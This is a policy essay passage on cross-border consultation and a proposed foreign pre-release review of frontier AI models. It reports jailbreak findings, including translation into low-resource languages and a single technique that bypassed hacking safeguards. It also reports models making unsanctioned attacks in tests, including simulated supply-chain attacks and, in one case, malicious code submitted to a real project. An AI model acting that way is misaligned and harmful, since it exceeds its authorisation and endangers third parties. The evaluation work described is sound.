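| Case | Did foreigners hear in time? | What could they withhold? | Did the decision change? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temelín (Austria) | Assessment came after start-up | A vote on EU entry | Only its terms | Conditions, monitoring |
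| Fukushima (China) | Before the release, after the choice of method | A seafood market | No | Monitoring |
| Ostrovets (Lithuania) | Yes | Electricity purchases | No | Reports to the treaty committee |
| American surveillance (EU) | No, they learned from a leak | Flows of personal data | Only its terms | Conditions, a complaints body |
| Bird flu samples (Indonesia) | No | Virus samples | Only its terms | Payment, a share of vaccines |
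| Intelsat (Comsat's partners) | Yes, as negotiators | Ground stations, phone traffic | Only its terms | Votes and management |
| Barsebäck (Denmark) | Yes, and Denmark first agreed | Little | Yes | The activity |
| Garrison (Canada) | Before work reached the disputed part | Little | Yes | The activity |
| Kiruna balloon flight (Saami) | No | Little | Yes | The activity |
| Minot pipeline (Manitoba) | Yes, but without a full study | Little, though a US judge halted work | Only its terms | Conditions, a seat on a planning team |
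| Starship (Britain) | Before the ninth flight | Little | Only its terms | Conditions |
| Fukushima (Pacific islands) | Before the release, after the choice of method | Little | No | Information |
| Marshall Islands | No | Nothing | No | Some precautions, late payment |
| Hinkley Point C (Ireland, Germany) | No | Little | No | Information, after approval |
| Botnia pulp mill (Argentina) | No | Little | No | Nothing that the court ordered |

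Foreign parties with bargaining power mostly got better terms. Four of the six got the deciding side to pay or change its conditions, but none stopped it from going ahead. Indonesia and Comsat's partners wanted access and weren't trying to stop anything. Austria, Lithuania and China were, but each faced a government that had already spent a great deal of money or had nowhere else to put its water. Lithuania's refusal to buy Belarusian electricity came when the reactor was already running, too late to prevent its construction.

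The foreigners who did stop something had little bargaining power, but each group had allies inside the deciding country. Swedish voters had already chosen to leave nuclear power, Congress was hearing American complaints about the cost of the Garrison project, and Swedish environmental groups signed the Saami letter about the balloon. The Danes, the Canadians and the Saami turned these domestic doubts into decisions about a particular reactor, canal or flight. An ally with a grievance isn't enough, as the Japanese fishers show. The allies seem to need to be people the government can't easily overrule or pay off.

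Early warning mattered less than supporters of notification might hope. The Pacific islands and Lithuania heard well in advance but couldn't change the main decision, while the Saami learned by accident and got the flight cancelled within weeks. Notice probably helps most before construction starts. Canada objected to the Garrison project before work reached the part it cared about, so Congress could drop that part cheaply, whereas Sweden had to pay over a billion euros to close reactors that were already working.

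Whether consultation changes a decision also depends on the kind of disagreement. American and Canadian specialists could study together whether Missouri water would carry parasites north, and officials on both sides accepted the answer. At Fukushima, the IAEA could likewise tell Japan whether its figures were right. But nobody gave the Pacific panel a way to reopen the question of whether to release the water into the sea at all. Consultation did better at correcting a plan than at challenging whether it should go ahead, and much of what people abroad want to say about a dangerous project or AI model is about whether it should go ahead.

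Based on this record, a country like Ghana could expect consultation on a frontier model to produce some information, perhaps a tighter filter, and perhaps reports of misuse. It would be much less likely to get a delay unless Americans also wanted one. The information, filter and reports would be worth very little if the developer released the model's weights.

The evidence on access is thinner and more discouraging. Indonesia and Comsat's partners are the only clear examples in the table, and both had something to trade. Two cases can't establish a rule, but neither gives much reason to expect that a hospital with only a good argument would be allowed to use a model.

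### What the table can't count

The table includes these fifteen cases because somebody sued, marched, petitioned or wrote a history, so they are not a random sample. People rarely write histories of consultations that went smoothly, such as one in which a neighbour asked for a taller chimney and got it. Six of the fifteen cases concern nuclear power, although it accounts for a small share of cross-border effects. Several rows also depend on a judgement about causes that a fair-minded historian could reverse. For example, if the treatment plant on the Minot pipeline was built because of American drinking-water rules, Manitoba's case would be an expensive near-miss instead of a modest success.

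The table probably makes consultation look less effective than it is, because famous disputes tend to be the ones where quieter talks had already failed. A developer who expects a complaint may also move a site or add a filter before telling anyone, which leaves no record. An earlier dispute can lead to steps like Britain's early notice to Ireland about Sizewell C, which is known only because officials published the paperwork. The table can also err in the other direction, because a government can describe something it always meant to do as a response to foreign comments. American regulators may have done this with the extra airspace they closed for Starship.

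Routine consultations are far more common than these disputes. A review of the Espoo Convention by UNECE (2008), the UN body that administers it, lists 24 countries that reported cross-border assessments in a single reporting period. The number of assessments has since risen sharply with new wind farms and power projects, according to *Transboundary environmental impact assessment*, from Finland's environmental administration. An earlier UNECE review of actual cases (2000) advised governments to plan their contacts in advance to avoid delays.

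A list of procedures shows how many took place, but not how often consultation changed a project. To measure that, researchers would have to take every project notified in a given period, compare the design sent to the neighbours with the design officials approved, and check whether each change answered a foreign objection. They would also need to look at similar projects far from any border, since developers alter their plans after domestic comments too. The result would still miss changes that developers made before sending the first notice. But because it would include little-known wind farms and pipelines, it would be much better evidence about consultation than fifteen well-known disputes.

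## Could foreigners review an AI model before its release?

Consultation has more often improved the terms of a decision than reversed it, and it has worked best before anyone starts building. For a frontier model, the equivalent period is the weeks between completion and release. Sceptics say foreigners can't use those weeks because nobody can predict which countries a general-purpose model will affect, developers move too fast, sharing test results gives away secrets, and nobody can recall open weights. But one foreign government already tests American models before release, so there is some experience to check these objections against.

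### How Britain gets to test American models

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, inside a government department. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), citing the Telegraph, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that let the institute see unreleased models. The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has agreements with those three and with Microsoft and xAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

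Developers get something in return. The AI Security Institute says its specialists look for weaknesses both to inform governments and to help the companies secure their systems. The British and American bodies tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024, as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* records. (NIST is the American standards agency that houses the testing centre.)

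The institute measures how well a model can hack and tries to get past its safeguards. Its experts found a single technique that made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answer every malicious hacking request the company had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test run before the model's public release. Testers gave GPT-6 Astra a hacking exercise and watched whether it would attack targets outside the exercise, for example through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated everything, so nothing real was at risk, and the testers turned off OpenAI's hacking filters to see what the model would try. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often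 than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had.

OpenAI wrote on launch day that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries. Its evidence included more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, in which Astra seriously misbehaved about half as often as Sol. But the foreign tester found a problem in a situation that OpenAI's overview doesn't mention. Both findings could be right, because the tests were so different. The public learned of the problem on 28 September, 25 days after the launch.

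The institute's work has led developers to fix flaws. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. NIST says that OpenAI and Anthropic made "concrete security improvements" after American tests run in partnership with the British. The institute's findings are not publicly known to have delayed or cancelled any launch.

### The White House request

In September, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked for American officials to review new models before the institute did, Stan reports. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and had not given it to the institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic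 had declined to submit a model.

The official also said that this had been American policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier. Washington may have gone first that time too, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

The institute regained access after 17 days. Butcher, again citing the Telegraph, credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. By 1 December the institute was publishing results for a newer OpenAI model. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests with the hacking safeguards off, which requires OpenAI's cooperation, but doesn't specify whether the tests took place before release.

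The September dispute was about which government would test first. Washington did not object in principle to a foreign government testing American models once American officials had finished. A plan for foreign review therefore has to let American officials go first and still leave foreign reviewers time before release.

### Nobody knows which countries a model will affect

Notifying every state avoids part of this problem, but testers can't examine a model's effects on 190 countries one by one. They can look for ways people abroad differ from the people the developer had in mind, and language is the easiest difference to test.

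In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, researchers at Brown University in the United States, translated 520 harmful English requests with Google Translate and tried them on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Fewer than 1 per cent of the English requests got harmful help. When the researchers tried each request in Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, 79 per cent got harmful help in at least one of those languages. In Zulu alone, about half did.

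Yue Deng and colleagues found the same year that ordinary users were at risk too. When people asked ChatGPT or GPT-4 unsafe questions in languages with little training data, such as Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, they got harmful answers about three times as often as in widely used languages.

In 2025 nine members of the international network of safety institutes, including Kenya, Japan and Britain, ran a joint test led by Singapore. They tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. How well the safeguards worked varied by language and kind of harm. AI and human graders also disagreed in places, so testers who can't read Telugu shouldn't rely on AI graders. Both models were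 already public, so the test came too late to change these releases, though it could improve later models.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such tricks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, though its launch overview doesn't break the result down by language. A developer has its own reason to close a safety gap in Zulu, because a criminal in Ohio could exploit it with Google Translate. It has less reason to fix a model that gives Swahili speakers poor advice about medicines, since this mostly hurts people abroad. Foreign review would add most where the harm falls outside the developer's home country.

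The software that reviewers test models against can also differ from what foreigners use. The institute's newest simulated network, Zero Energy, imitates a company's network. Its designers put it through a security review and didn't deliberately plant a way in, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke through it. The hospital in Accra may run a patient-records program that its maker stopped updating years ago, and an American reviewer looking for threats to national security has no particular reason to test a model against that program.

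Testing a model before its release can show what could go wrong, but it cannot predict how much harm the model will do. It also works only for harms that show up within a few weeks. If a model leads companies to close call centres in Nairobi and move the work back to their home countries, a month of laboratory testing will not reveal that in advance. Foreigners will need some other way to raise these slower harms.

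### Releases come too fast

A developer can lose customers in a month, so the six months that the International Law Commission's articles allow for a reply would be far too long for a model release. According to the Center for American Progress, GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to reported approval for a broad release in 12 days, even with a staggered launch.

American developers that join the voluntary review already accept a wait of up to 30 days. Foreign testers would add no delay if they worked during those days, but they would add a second month if they had to wait until the Americans finished, and the companies would be right to complain about that.

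Some of the pressure to release quickly also comes from rivals that are months behind. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. On that measure, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the lead. But Anthropic and OpenAI are much closer to each other than either is to DeepSeek, so it would be easier for them to wait if both had to.

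Foreigners who want access would have to wait too. That delay seems justified for a model that can break into well-defended networks, but not for every minor update, so only a higher rating or a major change should trigger foreign review, as with notification.

### Sharing results gives away secrets

A review before release would need to protect several secrets, since someone could steal the model, use the test results to plan an attack, or sell news of an unannounced launch.

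Testers can examine a model without having its files, through accounts that the developer controls, logs and can shut off. The British institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes already use. Officials in Accra without access of their own could write a test in Inspect and send it to a tester with access, who would run it and send back the score.

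Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the institute, told the Guardian that the companies' security is too weak to keep a hostile country from taking their models, according to Butcher. This weakens the claim that foreign testers would expose models that are now secure. It is also a reason for care, because every extra account gives a thief another way in, and the testers' accounts would be the most dangerous because their safeguards would be switched off.

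Testing can go wrong even if nothing is stolen. In July 2026, during one of the British institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, although the institute says nobody was harmed. If the best-funded institute can make that mistake, a hundred new ones would make more such mistakes.

The sensible approach is to have a small group of institutes, perhaps a dozen, test the model and to send every other government a summary that identifies the weakness without describing the attack. News of the launch would probably leak within a day of reaching 190 governments, so the summary should contain nothing that would do much harm if published. A hostile government would learn that a model with strong hacking abilities was coming, but companies often announce that themselves.

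### Thirty days, day by day

Suppose an American company has finished a closed model that is much better at hacking than anything on sale and plans to sell it as an online service. It gives the model to the US government on day 1. The schedule below fits the steps of the Espoo procedure into the 30 days that the June order allows.

| Days | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | American head start | US officials confirm that the model passes the hacking threshold. The developer sets up accounts for foreign testers |
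| 4 | Notification | Every state gets a one-page notice with the model's rating, the planned form of release and the deadlines |
| 4–7 | Requests | States tell the testers which languages and which kinds of software to try |
| 5–16 | Testing | Testers run a common set of tests, then the requested ones. They report serious flaws to the developer the same day |
| 17 | Results | The developer and the US government get everything. Other states get a summary without attack methods |
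| 17–25 | Repair | The developer fixes what it can, and testers repeat the tests that failed |
| 18–21 | Comment | States say what they want changed, including who should get early access |
| 26–28 | Drafting | The developer and US officials answer the main comments |
| 29 | Reasoned reply | States receive the answers and the decision |
| 30 | Release | The developer launches, narrows the launch or waits |

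Ghana's health ministry could use this schedule even if it had no laboratory of its own. By day 7 it would ask for tests in Twi, a language widely spoken in Ghana, and against the old records program that its hospitals use. The tester would give the model the same 200 requests for help with hacking, once in English and once in Twi. Suppose, using invented figures, that the filter stops 196 of them in English but only 150 in Twi, so 2 per cent get through in English and 25 per cent in Twi. The developer would learn of the gap on day 10 and have until day 25 to fix it, perhaps by translating every request into English before the filter reads it. The tester would then run the 200 requests again.

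The records program is a harder problem, because the developer can't repair somebody else's software. When the ministry learns on day 17 that the model broke into the program, the hospital has 13 days to take the computers that run it off the internet and copy its records to a disk in a locked cupboard. That would give the hospital real protection even if nobody in Washington or San Francisco changed anything.

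During the comment period, the ministry could ask the company to restrict hacking help in Twi until the filter works, and to give Ghanaian hospitals early use of the model to find flaws in their own systems. The first request is for protection and would place little burden on the company. Officials in Washington might refuse the second, which is for access. The reply would have to include a reason, which Ghana does not get now.

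Under this schedule, foreign testing would shrink from twelve days to six if Washington wanted the first ten days to itself. A 17-day suspension like September's would leave no time for it. Members of the public abroad couldn't comment in four days on an unannounced model, so their views would have to come earlier, as general rules on acceptable risk that testers could apply to each model.

Someone would also have to be responsible for replying to a foreign review. If companies decide on releases, as the White House maintains, the developer would have to answer for its filters and launch date, and the government for the partner list and anything else it had asked for. A developer could do much of its part now, without a treaty or a new law, as long as the government didn't ask it to stop.

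### Who would do the testing

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like the British one in 10 other countries. That figure comes from the 2024 announcement of the international network, whose ten founding members included Britain and the European Union, so it may be slightly wrong and out of date. Germany has since set up an institute, according to LawAI, a legal research group. A reasonable estimate is about a dozen. Even if the EU's AI Office acts for all 27 of its members, more than 150 of the UN's 193 member states have no such body to review a model for them.

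A country can have an institute without being able to test a frontier model in twelve days. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of the British institute as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. Most of the others have no comparable public record of testing models before release.

The other 150 states would therefore need to share testers. If each sent in one request, a dozen testers would have about 12 or 13 each, roughly one for every day of testing. Many requests would overlap, since a test in Swahili would serve both Kenya and Tanzania, and the same old records program probably runs in hospitals on several continents. If Kenya's institute did the testing for all of Africa, it would have to work for 53 other countries on a Kenyan budget. It would make more sense for richer institutes to run the tests while African specialists write the prompts and mark the answers.

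Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain could be an honest broker because its institute doesn't belong to either AI superpower. They have a point, and the institute did publish an awkward finding about GPT-6 Astra. But its job is to protect Britain, and a tester that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism of the company's products. A Ghanaian official might also hesitate to rely on the institute because the White House interrupted the institute's access so quickly. Several testers in different regions would be harder to pressure or cut off all at once, though a developer would have to trust all of them.

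### Partners, the public and open weights

The same 30 days would do different work for different kinds of release.

When a developer gives a model only to a few approved partners, foreigners mostly have an interest in access. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't reach, but the partners can find and fix flaws in their own systems while everyone else waits. Anthropic said of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to bring in more domestic and international partners. Ghana would want to use the comment period to ask to become a partner. A partner phase also gives testers more time to work on protections for rare languages and old software while a few dozen companies use the model.

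Foreign review works best when a model is released to the public as a service, because the developer can change the filters at any time. A gap that testers find on day 40 is therefore still worth reporting. If the tests in Twi aren't finished in time, the company can launch everywhere and keep hacking help in Twi switched off for two more weeks. On 9 October President Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times. Copies of those reports would help foreign testers decide where to look next.

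Nobody can recall open weights once they are published, so review can help only before release. Most of the schedule would not work for open models, because there is little point in repairing filters that users can remove. Testers would have to judge the model with its safeguards off, as the British institute already does, and the only important question left for comment would be whether to publish the weights at all.

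Foreigners would seldom get to comment on an open model before its release, because the American review leaves them out. Chinese companies develop open models, and so do Meta and Nvidia, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026).

Testing closed models could also help people prepare for open-weight ones. If, as British figures indicate, open models match the hacking skills of closed ones four to seven months later, a test of a closed model is also a forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download. The notice Ghana received on day 4 would warn its hospitals about both the new service and an unfiltered copy with much the same abilities that might arrive within half a year. The hospitals would have at least a date to work towards, though the gap has shrunk from the six to ten months the institute measured through most of 2025.
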